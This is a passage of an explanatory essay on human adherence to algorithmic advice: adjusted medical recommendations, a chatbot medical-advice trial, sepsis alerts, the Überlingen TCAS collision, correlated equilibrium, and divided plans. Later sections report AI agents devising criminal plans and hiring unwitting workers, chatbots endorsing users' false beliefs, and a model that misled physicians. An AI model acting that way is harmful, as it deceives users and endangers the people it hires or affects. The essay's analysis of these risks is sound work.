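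In the original example, the adjusted advice switches to the new treatment when adherence rises above 90%. Above that level it also corrects the instruction for State 3, so that a doctor who has chosen the usual treatment gets sound advice about what to do next. At 92% adherence, this correction raises the return from about 0.47 to 0.51. The correction is honest, and any plan that people may depart from should probably include sound instructions for those who do.

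At or below 0.90, the algorithm recommends what the doctor already does. This is harder to reconcile with honesty, because the recommendation no longer expresses the adviser's view of what is best. A doctor who thinks it does will wrongly conclude that the new treatment is no better than the usual one. A conscientious doctor who would have carried out the whole plan gets 0.50 instead of 0.55, because the recommendation is based on doctors in general, who are expected to be less reliable. A patient who asks for the best treatment is told instead which one should do best given how doctors in general are expected to carry it out.

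Adjusting advice to allow for how staff will change it may also backfire. In one of the insulin studies, staff who changed a dose typically lowered it. Suppose nurses routinely cut doses by a fifth, so a program recommends 10 units to get them to give 8. A new nurse who trusts the program gives all 10. If the other nurses find out that the program inflates its doses, they may cut them further, and the program would then have to inflate them more, until nobody could safely give the dose shown on the screen.

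Grand-Clément and Pauphilet acknowledge that trust can change adherence over time, but expect a full model of this to be intractable for complex problems. They also note that when the advice matches the usual treatment, nobody can tell whether the doctor followed it. A program that recommends the usual treatment because adherence was once 85% would therefore have trouble detecting a rise to 95%.

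The adjustment takes $\theta$ as given, so it rewards persuasion only if the system can raise $\theta$ through its choice of words, as the strategic adviser did by leaving out the side effects.

Adjusting advice to allow for how people will carry it out doesn't always mislead them. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a project in Alibaba's warehouses, where software recommends a box size for each order. Packers probably don't care whether the recommended box is the best one in theory. Researchers changed the recommendations for orders where workers seemed likely to overrule them, which reduced non-adherence by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

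It would be more honest to give doctors a conditional recommendation, to use the new treatment if they can see the whole plan through and otherwise keep to the usual one. Doctors can then judge how likely they are to complete the plan, which they may know better than the program does. But this advice takes longer to read, and doctors may be too optimistic about completing the plan.

### What gets lost between a chatbot and its user

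Advice can also go wrong before anyone acts on it, if the adviser gets an incomplete description of the problem or the user misses the important part of the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read a medical scenario, named conditions that might explain it and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

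| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbots | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users did, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming relevant conditions.

Information was lost in both directions during the conversations. Depending on the model, the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, far less often than when it was given the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely and found that in 16 of them the user's first message left out some of the necessary information. Only 7 of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later. Doctors ask questions because a patient may not know which symptoms matter.

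Information was also lost between the chatbot's reply and the user's final answer. Roughly half the users whose chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition did not include one in their answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did hardly better than someone picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

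Sometimes the advice itself was wrong. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One received correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other received advice to lie down in a dark room. Someone with those symptoms who followed the second reply could have died.

These were 2024 models, and current ones are much more capable. But the chatbots on their own named a relevant condition in nearly 95% of cases, so a lack of medical knowledge was not the main obstacle to naming one. A newer model would help mainly by asking better questions and making the important part of its answer harder to miss. It may well do both, but only a new trial with real users could show how much that helps. The participants were paid volunteers acting out a scenario, and someone who is really ill might describe their symptoms more fully, or panic and describe them worse.

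Developers can't reliably find this problem by having another language model play the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried it, the simulated patients named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, much more often than people did. The simulated patients' scores on each scenario also weren't clearly related to people's scores.

### Sepsis alerts and slow responses

Good advice can lose its value if people act on it late. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can worsen within hours. TREWS, a machine-learning system developed at Johns Hopkins, monitors hospital patients' records and alerts clinicians to possible cases, which they must then evaluate before deciding whether to treat. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022) reports that clinicians evaluated 89% of 31,591 alerts, but only 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the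 alerts they evaluated, so a clinician who interrupted other work to respond to an alert would usually have found no sepsis.

The main TREWS outcome study, from 2022, covered 590,736 monitored patients at five hospitals. It analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed promptly had better outcomes, including a lower death rate. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, classes the study as non-randomised. Nobody assigned patients to prompt or slow responses, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

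An invented example shows how large a gap this could create. Suppose 1,000 patients have obvious sepsis and 10% of them die, while another 1,000 have sepsis alongside a confusing illness and 20% die. Assume a prompt response has no effect on survival. If clinicians respond promptly to 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the confusing ones, 13.3% of patients with a prompt response die, compared with 17.5% of the rest. Researchers can adjust for differences that the records capture, but not for everything a clinician notices at the bedside. An understaffed ward may also be slow to answer alerts and slow at everything else. If clinicians respond fastest to the sickest patients, the bias could instead make a prompt response look less useful than it is.

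Randomised studies give better evidence that alerts can speed up treatment. The same review describes one with 598 emergency patients, in which an early-warning flag and an automatic message to a pharmacist reduced the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Over 28 days, the median time patients spent alive and out of hospital rose from 22.5 to 24.1 days. In a trial at a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. These studies randomised the alerts, not how quickly clinicians responded to them, so they don't show how much harm each hour of delay does. In the first study, the message to the pharmacist may also have mattered more than the flag, since it brought in a second person who could act.

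Sometimes the advice comes too late. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), a widely used sepsis model from the software company Epic reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. That figure fell to 53% when researchers used only data from before a clinician ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. The model had partly learned to detect that clinicians were already worried. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. The commentary credits much of TREWS's better record to the nurses and doctors who helped design it, but the two systems also differed in their training data and hospital support.

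### Carrying out a chatbot's advice word for word

Some people carry out advice promptly and exactly, and regret it. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for cases in which people handed over decisions that depended on their own values, such as whether to end a relationship.

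To protect users' privacy, language models classified the conversations and summarized common patterns. In one pattern, the chatbot wrote romantic messages for users across 50 to 100 or more exchanges, giving the exact wording, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before replying. Users seemed to send the messages with little or no change, then come back for the next one. These users came about as close as a person can to only carrying out instructions. They added almost nothing to the messages, even though they had met the other person and the chatbot's only information about that person was what they had typed.

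In the partial-adherence model, following the advice perfectly is best if the advised policy is the best one for what the person wants. A chatbot that has misunderstood the user's relationship, or never learned what the user cares about, doesn't have such a policy. The user might do much better by rewriting the message it suggests, or by waiting a day before sending it.

Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.018% of conversations that users had acted against their own values. Some of these users had sent messages that the chatbot drafted and then regretted it. Some said "it wasn't me", or that they should have trusted their own intuition. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 18,000 such conversations.

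The true rate is probably higher, because the method could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation to express it. Regret is also an unreliable sign of harm. In another 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs that the chatbot had endorsed. Some had acted on these beliefs by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators, and most still held them.

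The broader figures are less certain. The classifier flagged roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle as having at least a moderate potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so many conversations rated moderate may have been mild. Asking for a script also isn't necessarily harmful, since a user who struggles to write a polite letter to a landlord may get what they wanted and send it unchanged.

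Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

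## Matched advice to several people at once

Following half of a plan can be worse than ignoring all of it, and this can happen when two people each receive half. To switch a patient from one blood thinner to another, a hospital program might advise a doctor to stop the old drug and a pharmacist to supply the new one. The patient takes only one drug if both follow the advice or both ignore it. But if the doctor has doubts and continues the old drug while the pharmacist supplies the new one, the patient takes both and may bleed badly. The doctor's caution would have been harmless if the pharmacist had not followed the advice either.

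The risk grows with the number of people. If five people each independently follow their part 95% of the time, the whole plan goes ahead only 77% of the time. In nearly all the other cases, some follow the advice and others don't.

### The Überlingen collision

Pilots get matched advice from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. The equipment on each aircraft queries the transponders of others nearby and recalculates every second how long until they are closest. At high altitude, it announces "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before that point. If the danger remains at about 35 seconds, it issues a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb, climb". When both aircraft carry TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one crew gets advice to climb and the other to descend.

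TCAS uses fixed rules written by engineers, not machine learning. It still provides the clearest case of matched advice going wrong, because flight recorders preserved the advice and the pilots' responses almost to the second. A machine-learning system that gave the same advice to the same crews would also have failed.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were approaching each other at right angles near Überlingen in southern Germany, both at about 36,000 feet. The timeline below comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators.

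| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Boeing crew to descend and the Tupolev crew to climb, just as the Tupolev's pilot begins to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the "climb" advice, and the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
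| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing crew to descend faster, and they do |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report a "TCAS descent" by radio, but the controller doesn't hear it |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The controller had noticed the conflict late. He was working alone at two workstations and dealing with a delayed Airbus, and maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich, but couldn't get through.

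Specialists at EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter and found that the first advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. The controller's instruction came too late to preserve the required separation, but it would probably have prevented the collision too. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by impact, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level.

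| | Boeing stays level | Boeing descends |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev climbs** | They miss | They miss, as TCAS intended |
| **Tupolev descends** | They miss, as the controller intended | They collide |

Either plan would have worked if both crews had followed it. The BFU judged that the Boeing crew followed theirs correctly, but they died because the other crew followed a different one. If neither aircraft had carried TCAS, everyone would probably have survived. TCAS has prevented collisions elsewhere, but this accident shows that matched advice can be worse than no advice when only one side follows it.

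### Rules that supported both choices

The Tupolev crew had some reason to put the controller first. Their flight manual ranked lookout and controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, with TCAS as an additional instrument. But the same manual prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to TCAS advice. The manufacturer's guide likewise described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control but required pilots to follow an advisory that conflicted with a controller's clearance.

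International rules didn't make clear whether pilots should follow TCAS or a controller who contradicted it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, had warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but the warning was in an annex devoted mainly to technical specifications. Its operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". Of the two crews, only the Boeing pilots had practised TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator, and their exercises did not cover a controller contradicting TCAS.

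A very similar incident had happened over Japan in 2001, when two Japan Airlines planes, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10, were converging with a total of 677 people aboard. EUROCONTROL (2002) evidently describes this incident in a safety bulletin. The controller meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but mixed up the call signs, and the 747 crew began to descend instead. TCAS then advised the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's pilot could see the DC-10 and kept descending, as the airline's procedures at the time allowed, while the DC-10's pilot followed the advisory.

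The aircraft came within 10 metres of each other, according to Fullbrook, a journalist who covered the investigation. They missed because the DC-10's pilot saw what was happening and pulled up while the 747's crew dived more steeply. *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001* records that the violent manoeuvre injured 100 people on the 747.

Japanese investigators pressed ICAO to give TCAS priority, and calls for change grew after Überlingen. ICAO revised its rules in November 2003, according to Tokyo Weekender's *On this Day in Japan*. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction to manoeuvre, as the aviation safety site SKYbrary explains.

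### Correlated equilibrium

Game theory has a precise test for whether people do best by following matched advice. In 1974 the mathematician Robert Aumann introduced the *correlated equilibrium*. A mediator picks a combination of actions at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and tells each person only their own action. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if each person does best by following their instruction when the others follow theirs. This requirement is called the *obedience condition*.

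For two people, write $a$ for the action the mediator recommends to one of them, $a'$ for any alternative and $b$ for the recommendation to the other. If $u$ is the first person's payoff and $\mu(b \mid a)$ is the probability that the other was told $b$, given that the first was told $a$, the condition is

$$\sum_b \mu(b \mid a)\,u(a,b) \;\ge\; \sum_b \mu(b \mid a)\,u(a',b)$$

The standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can yield or dare. The first number in each cell is the first driver's payoff.

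| | Second driver yields | Second driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **First driver dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the mediator chooses the three outcomes without a crash with equal probability. A driver told to yield knows the other is equally likely to have been told to yield or to dare. Yielding is worth $(6+2)/2 = 4$ on average and daring is worth $(7+0)/2 = 3.5$, so the driver obeys. A driver told to dare knows the other was told to yield. Daring is then worth 7 and yielding 6, so the driver again obeys.

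Each driver averages $(6+7+2)/3 = 5$. Without a mediator, the drivers could each choose at random. In the equilibrium of that kind, each yields with probability 2/3, because at that rate yielding and daring are worth the same to the other driver:

$$6 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} + 2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} = 7 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 4.67$$

They also crash one time in nine, whereas drivers who follow the mediator never crash.

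The mediator's plan depends on keeping each driver's instruction secret from the other. If a driver told to yield found out that the other had the same instruction, daring would give them a payoff of 7 instead of 6, and the plan would fail.

Pilots don't have this temptation, since neither crew gains by endangering the other. The difficulty at Überlingen was that there were two mediators, and neither knew what the other had advised. For the Tupolev, climbing or descending was dangerous only if the Boeing did the same, so its crew did better to climb if they thought the Boeing was more likely to descend than to climb.

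The Tupolev's crew had good evidence that the Boeing was descending. TCAS gives opposite advice to two aircraft that both carry it, so "climb" in one cockpit implies "descend" in the other. The controller's instruction gave them no reason to expect the Boeing to climb. Their navigator even said that the other plane was going to pass beneath them, which was a reason not to descend. But the crew had only seconds to work this out. They could also have thought that the controller knew about a third aircraft above them, though there wasn't one.

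The Boeing crew's "descend" advisory met the obedience condition as long as the Tupolev crew followed theirs. The Boeing's captain could have heard the controller tell the Tupolev crew to descend, but the advisory sounded during the last second of that message. The BFU thinks the captain probably focused on the advisory and missed what the message implied.

### What makes it safe to follow

When both crews give precedence to the same source, each can predict what the other will do. Which source they choose matters less for this purpose. If both crews had put air traffic control first, the Boeing would have stayed at its assigned altitude and the Tupolev would have passed below it.

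TCAS is still the better choice in the last seconds because it updates every second. Controllers' radar usually updates every 4 to 10 seconds, according to EUROCONTROL, and in Zurich that night it updated every 12. Looking outside is a poor alternative, since at night and high altitude pilots can hardly judge another aircraft's height or path until it is too late.

A precedence rule also has to cover people who can't carry out their part. EUROCONTROL describes two cases in which a Boeing 737 was already at its maximum altitude when TCAS advised a climb. One pilot decided to descend instead, towards an aircraft that was correctly descending. The other climbed only about 100 feet, but this still increased the separation. EUROCONTROL advises pilots who can't climb to at least stay level, so that the other crew's advice remains useful.

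Advice also needs to change when someone departs from it. Aumann's mediator gives each person one instruction, and the obedience condition assumes that everybody else complies. The TCAS version on both aircraft at Überlingen could reverse its advice only under strict conditions, one of which was that the aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending at nearly the same rate, less than 100 feet apart, so TCAS never advised the Boeing crew to climb. It advised them to descend faster, and the altitude gap shrank when they did.

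The conditions were strict because pilots would lose trust in a system that kept changing its advice. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident, and in EUROCONTROL's simulation it produced a reversal that would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing crew had followed it. Version 7.1, which SKYbrary says is now mandatory in Europe, can reverse its advice in encounters like the one over Japan. Reversals also carry a risk, because a crew that has been going the wrong way may correct itself just as the other crew's advice changes.

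People also need to know what the others have done. Under ICAO's rules, a controller had to stop directing an aircraft once its pilot reported following an advisory. But the Tupolev crew never reported theirs, and the Boeing crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it, partly because the controller had been talking to the Tupolev crew on the same frequency. The radar display did not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision.

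FlightGlobal reports that the BFU recommended sending TCAS advisories to controllers automatically. At Überlingen, this could not have prevented the controller's first instruction to descend, which ended just as the advisories began. A message arriving within a few seconds might have prevented the second instruction, which the BFU believes confirmed the pilots' decision. Sharing information is much easier to justify here than in the game of Chicken, because a crew that learns what the other is doing has no reason to exploit it.

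### How often pilots follow TCAS

Pilots still often respond to TCAS too weakly or too slowly. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, collected before October 2020. By a strict reading of industry guidance, eight seconds after an advisory, pilots had followed it in 38% of cases and were going the opposite way in 34%.

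The second figure may include pilots who were following the advice, because most advisories were to level off and an aircraft that was still slowing its climb or descent could count as going the opposite way. When Michalski and Drozdowski allowed five seconds to react and a normal rate of acceleration, 55% of responses were correct and only 1% were opposite. The table uses this method.

| Advisory | Followed | Too weak | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
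|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% | 3% |
| Descend | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% | 4% |
| Level off | 65% | 28% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| All | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% | 4% |

Pilots did worst on advice to climb or descend, the kind the two crews received at Überlingen. Among close encounters with a "descend" advisory, the aircraft passed an average of 407 feet apart vertically in the four cases where the pilot followed it by the strict method, and 60 feet apart in the two where the pilot did the opposite. The sample is very small, but the difference is in the expected direction.

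Both aircraft received advice in only 172 of the 1,084 encounters. In the rest, a pilot who ignored TCAS could still cause a collision, but the collision could not result from another crew following its own advice. If two crews each follow their advice 55% of the time, independently, both do so in about 30% of encounters. This low figure overstates the danger, because a weak response in the right direction still helps. If each crew goes the opposite way 1% of the time, at least one does so in about one encounter in 50.

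Pilots' own accounts are more favourable overall. The 3,800 pilots surveyed for EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA NOT FOLLOWED* reported not following 15% of advisories, most often because they could see the other aircraft. Pilots who climb too gently may well believe they have complied. But the two sources must differ in more than how strictly they judge pilots, because the survey found a higher rate of opposite responses (6%) than the radar study did (1%).

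Some crews don't receive their half of the advice. In two weeks of airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found that 0.6% spent at least five minutes with TCAS in a mode that announces traffic but gives no resolution advisories. TCAS was not operating on another 1.4%. An approaching aircraft's TCAS can still advise its own crew, but it can't coordinate that advice with the other aircraft.

Manufacturers have partly automated the response. Airbus offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and the flight director, the display that guides a pilot's manual flying. On the A380 and A350, the function can fly the climb or descent without pilot action, according to 50SkyShades' *risks from in flight pilot error persist*. The pilot then stops the manoeuvre if necessary instead of approving it.

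Automation doesn't guarantee compliance, because pilots can take back control. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found that pilots complied fully in 68% of experimental runs. Automatic execution raised the overall rate of full compliance but greatly reduced compliance with "crossing climb" advisories, which send an aircraft up through the other's altitude. Pilots may have intervened because the autopilot seemed to be flying them towards the danger.

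Where automatic execution works, the other crew has a better reason to follow their own advice, because they can be more confident of what the automated aircraft will do. Doing the opposite of their advice also becomes more dangerous, because the automated aircraft is more likely to be moving in the same direction.

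## Plans of which each person sees only a part

At Überlingen, the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS, but some plans do harm only when everyone carries out their part. Suppose an older patient goes home from hospital after a fall, and discharge software divides the follow-up among three people. It advises the family doctor to restart the patient's ACE inhibitor, a common drug for high blood pressure, the pharmacist to supply an anti-inflammatory painkiller for a bruised hip, and the visiting nurse to give water tablets, which the hospital sent home with the patient, for swollen ankles. Each step is ordinary, but the three drugs together can injure an older person's kidneys. The pharmacist has no record of the water tablets, the doctor hasn't heard about the painkiller, and the nurse's instructions cover only the ankles.

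Information gets lost this way with or without software. In *Collaborative medication management for older adults after hospital discharge*, a nurse describes a woman who reacted badly to her medication after a hospital stay. The nurse phoned the woman's family doctor, who had received no paperwork about her. *Using novel Canadian resources to improve medication reconciliation at discharge* gives older figures suggesting that hospitals change the dose or frequency of a drug for 31% of patients. Most patients collect their new prescriptions within days, long before the discharge summary reaches the people who treat them at home.

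Nobody in these cases wants to hurt the patient, so one phone call from someone well informed might fix the problem. A plan is harder to stop if the software or its user has a harmful aim. The model that misled 225 physicians had to show a doctor each harmful option, and the doctor had some chance of recognising it as harmful. If only the combination of steps is harmful, each person may see nothing wrong with their own part.

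### The arithmetic of noticing

Suppose a person who sees the whole of a harmful plan objects with probability 60%. Now divide the plan among five people, each of whom objects with probability $q$, and assume that one objection is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the chance that the plan stops is

$$1-(1-q)^5$$

With $q = 5\%$, the chance that at least one of the five people objects is 23%, so dividing the plan has made an objection less likely. With $q = 20\%$ it is 67%, which is higher than the chance that one person who saw everything would object. The two chances are equal when $q$ is about 17%, so the group can be as likely to raise an objection as someone who sees the whole plan, even if each member is much less likely to.

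Whether a plan falls above or below 17% depends mainly on whether any single part looks harmful. If one part is a dose ten times too high, a competent nurse may well refuse to give it, and involving more people creates more chances to catch it. If every part looks normal, people may object hardly more often than they would to a harmless plan. Expertise doesn't help much without the relevant facts. A pharmacist who knows how the three drugs interact can't object to the combination if the water tablets aren't on the record.

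Adding more people doesn't necessarily help, because each of them may see less of the plan. Ten people who each object with probability 2.5% stop the plan 22% of the time, about the same as five people at 5%. Making everyone more suspicious means that more harmless plans are stopped too. If five people each object to 5% of harmless plans, together they stop 23% of them.

The assumption of independence is doubtful because people who work on the same plan usually hear the same account of it. Suppose the software gives all five people the same explanation. Half the time nobody objects to it, and the other half each person independently objects with probability 40%. Each person still objects 20% of the time overall, but the chance of at least one objection falls from 67% to 46%. In a hospital, the shared explanation may just be an assumption that somebody has checked the list.

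People may also feel less concern when they are one link in a chain. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* used brain scans and recordings of electrical brain activity to study people who ordered a painful shock, passed the order on or delivered it. People's empathy for the victim's pain was different when they gave or relayed the order than when they delivered the shock themselves. The researchers conclude that hierarchies make it easier to harm others because they divide empathy and the sense of agency among several people. But someone with an innocent-looking part of a plan may not know that there is a victim, so the experiment is more relevant to people who already suspect that the plan could hurt someone.

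The assumption that one objection stops the plan may be even weaker. Software that hires people can offer a refused task to someone else. If it tries up to three people for each of five tasks, and each person refuses with probability 20%, all three refuse a given task only 0.8% of the time. The chance that the plan stops is then about 4%, compared with 67% if the software tries only one person per task. A refusal protects the victim only if the task is hard to reassign or somebody with the power to stop the whole plan hears about it.

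### The problem of many hands

When such a plan does harm, it may be difficult to say who is morally responsible. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the *problem of many hands* in government, where many officials contribute to decisions in different ways. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson argued that both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and that it is better to ask what each person caused and whether they acted willingly.

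In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) explains how to apply those criteria. Ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be responsible for a particular mistake they didn't foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. The manager of a hospital's discharge service may never have heard of the patient with the bruised hip, but should know that discharge letters go missing.

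Thompson also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same. If it excused one person, it would excuse all the others, and nobody would be responsible. This matters a great deal for tasks that software can reassign in seconds, because someone else often would have done them.

These criteria don't remove the problem entirely. Braham and van Hees distinguish a *responsibility void*, where nobody is responsible for the outcome, from *fragmented responsibility*, where different people are responsible for different features of it. After the discharge, the hospital manager might be responsible for the missing letter and the pharmacist for not asking about other medicines. Each fault is minor compared with a kidney injury, and punishing people for their own faults may never amount to holding anyone responsible for the whole injury. Thompson accepts that this often happens in large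 organisations.

### When the person who acts is innocent

Under the long-standing criminal law doctrine of *innocent agency*, a person who unknowingly carries out a crime for someone guilty counts as that person's instrument. The Attorney-General's Department's *11.3 Innocent agency*, part of a guide to Australia's federal criminal code, illustrates the doctrine with an English case from 1840. A mother gave her baby's nurse a vial of poison, described it as medicine and asked the nurse to give it to the baby. The nurse did not, but the nurse's five-year-old son found the vial and gave the baby the poison. The law treated the boy's act as the mother's, so she was guilty of murder.

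Under the Australian code, the planner must have the state of mind that the offence requires and must have procured, meaning intentionally caused, the other person's conduct. A court can combine the innocent person's conduct with the planner's, so dividing up a crime doesn't in itself protect its planner, but the doctrine applies only if the planner can be guilty.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, could plan crimes for which nobody is guilty. In the paper's scenario, a user gives an agent a lawful goal, and the agent devises a criminal way to reach it and hires people online for the physical tasks. The workers don't know what their tasks add up to, the user does not intend a crime, and the developer does not foresee one. The agent does the planning, but it is not a legal person and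 cannot have criminal intent. Krook considers the lack of a guilty party unjust to the victim and a failure of deterrence.

### How wide the gap is

Krook examines five scenarios with four parties in each: the user, the AI system, the developer and the worker. By Krook's count, liability is clear in only 1 of the 20 combinations, depends on someone's knowledge, intent or negligence in 10, and is absent in 9. This count makes the gap in liability look wider than it is. The AI system accounts for five of the nine, since it can't be liable in any scenario. Someone can also be held responsible for a crime if just one party is guilty, so the better measure is the number of scenarios in which no one is liable.

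A user who sets out to commit a crime through unwitting workers is guilty, as Krook agrees. A user who hides their identity may escape punishment, as may someone who posts a letter bomb without a return address. Workers who suspect a crime and choose not to ask can also be guilty. Krook's argument therefore applies mainly when no human meant any harm and the workers had no reason for suspicion.

Even without intent, a user can be guilty of some crimes through recklessness, which means knowing of a risk and unreasonably taking it. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission of England and Wales, describes a hypothetical company whose AI system writes to investors. Nobody checks the messages, and the system learns that false statements win more business. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show that the company knew the system might send false statements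 and took that risk unreasonably. This could be difficult if the risk had seemed remote, so the example supports Krook's claim that a gap is possible.

The Law Commission adds that such gaps also exist outside AI and are not always a fault in the law. Many harms occur without anyone committing a crime. If the doctor, pharmacist and nurse in the discharge case each acted sensibly on what they knew, few people would want to prosecute them. The case for changing the law is stronger when a user profits from leaving a system unsupervised and can then plead ignorance of what it did. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer's commentary, points out that such a system can write an unlawful instruction that its user never reviewed and could not have predicted. The defence of ignorance should weaken as such failures become better known, because users will find it harder to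 claim they had no warning.

English law also reaches further than Krook suggests in one respect and less far in another. Krook writes that people who help with a planned crime generally escape liability if it doesn't go ahead, unless they encouraged it. But according to *Secondary Liability In The Criminal Law*, the offences in the Serious Crime Act 2007 apply whether or not the encouraged crime takes place. Krook also suggests that a user could be liable for a larger crime that they merely foresaw as possible. But according to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, the current test, from a case called *Jogee*, is intention.

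### What it would cost to close the gap

Most of Krook's proposals would make someone liable without proof of criminal intent. *Strict liability* goes furthest, because it requires no proof of carelessness either. The table lists the main options Krook discusses for people and companies, along with their drawbacks. Krook identifies most of these drawbacks, but not those in the last row.

| Change | Who would answer | Main cost |
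|---|---|---|
| Require a person to approve the system's decisions | User | There may be hundreds of decisions, and the reviewer may come to rely on the system |
| Strict liability for known dangers, as for the keeper of a dangerous animal | User | It doesn't cover a system that has never behaved dangerously before |
| Make it a crime to bypass a model's safety limits | User | It could catch researchers who test those limits |
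| Infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies | Developer | It requires changes to civil and criminal law |
| Strict liability for harm to society on a large scale | Developer | Developers would be liable even for failures they had tried hard to prevent |
| A duty to take care, and strict liability for commonly known risks | Worker | It falls on the people who know least about the plan |

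Krook rejects punishing the AI system itself. A user could start a new copy after a ban, and punishing the whole model would affect copies that had done nothing wrong.

The proposal for workers is the hardest to defend. A duty to be careful makes sense if a task is plainly suspicious, such as accepting a large money transfer from a stranger. But strict liability would punish people whom the doctrine of innocent agency protects, and give workers a reason to refuse harmless tasks too. Krook also notes that when the user is anonymous, the worker may be the only person the police can identify. Prosecutors would then have a strong incentive to charge someone who carried out one errand and never saw the plan.

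### A marketplace where software can hire people

Such hiring is already possible. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents post tasks and pay people to do them. An agent that can offer and release payment is acting on the world as well as giving advice, but it still needs a person to agree before anything physical happens. In December 2026 RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles, though a profile doesn't show that anyone has done any work.

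*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examines all 303 postings that were publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 came through programmatic channels, which let software post without using the website. This doesn't prove that an AI system decided to hire anyone, because a person can use the same channels directly or approve each posting. Some of the 99 do look automated, since about 42% of consecutive programmatic postings appeared less than a minute apart, compared with 17% of those made through the website. But a simple script written by a person can also post quickly, so the timing is stronger evidence that software made the postings than that an AI system decided to make them.

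People who took the tasks could not tell who was hiring them. The marketplace labelled the poster as "human" in 300 of the 303 cases, including all 99 programmatic ones. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports a later study by Iman YeckehZaare in which 87% of 779 listings carried the label "human", with no public data to check the label against. The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, said most listings come from people who run or use agents. That makes a malicious or careless human user a more immediate concern than a system acting on its own.

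To see whether screening could catch harmful tasks, Mehta and Deshkumar labelled each posting independently and then settled their disagreements. They found requests that pointed to fraud, impersonation and other abuse. Seven simple rules, based on keywords and thresholds, flagged 52 postings, 51 of which the researchers had judged relevant to security.

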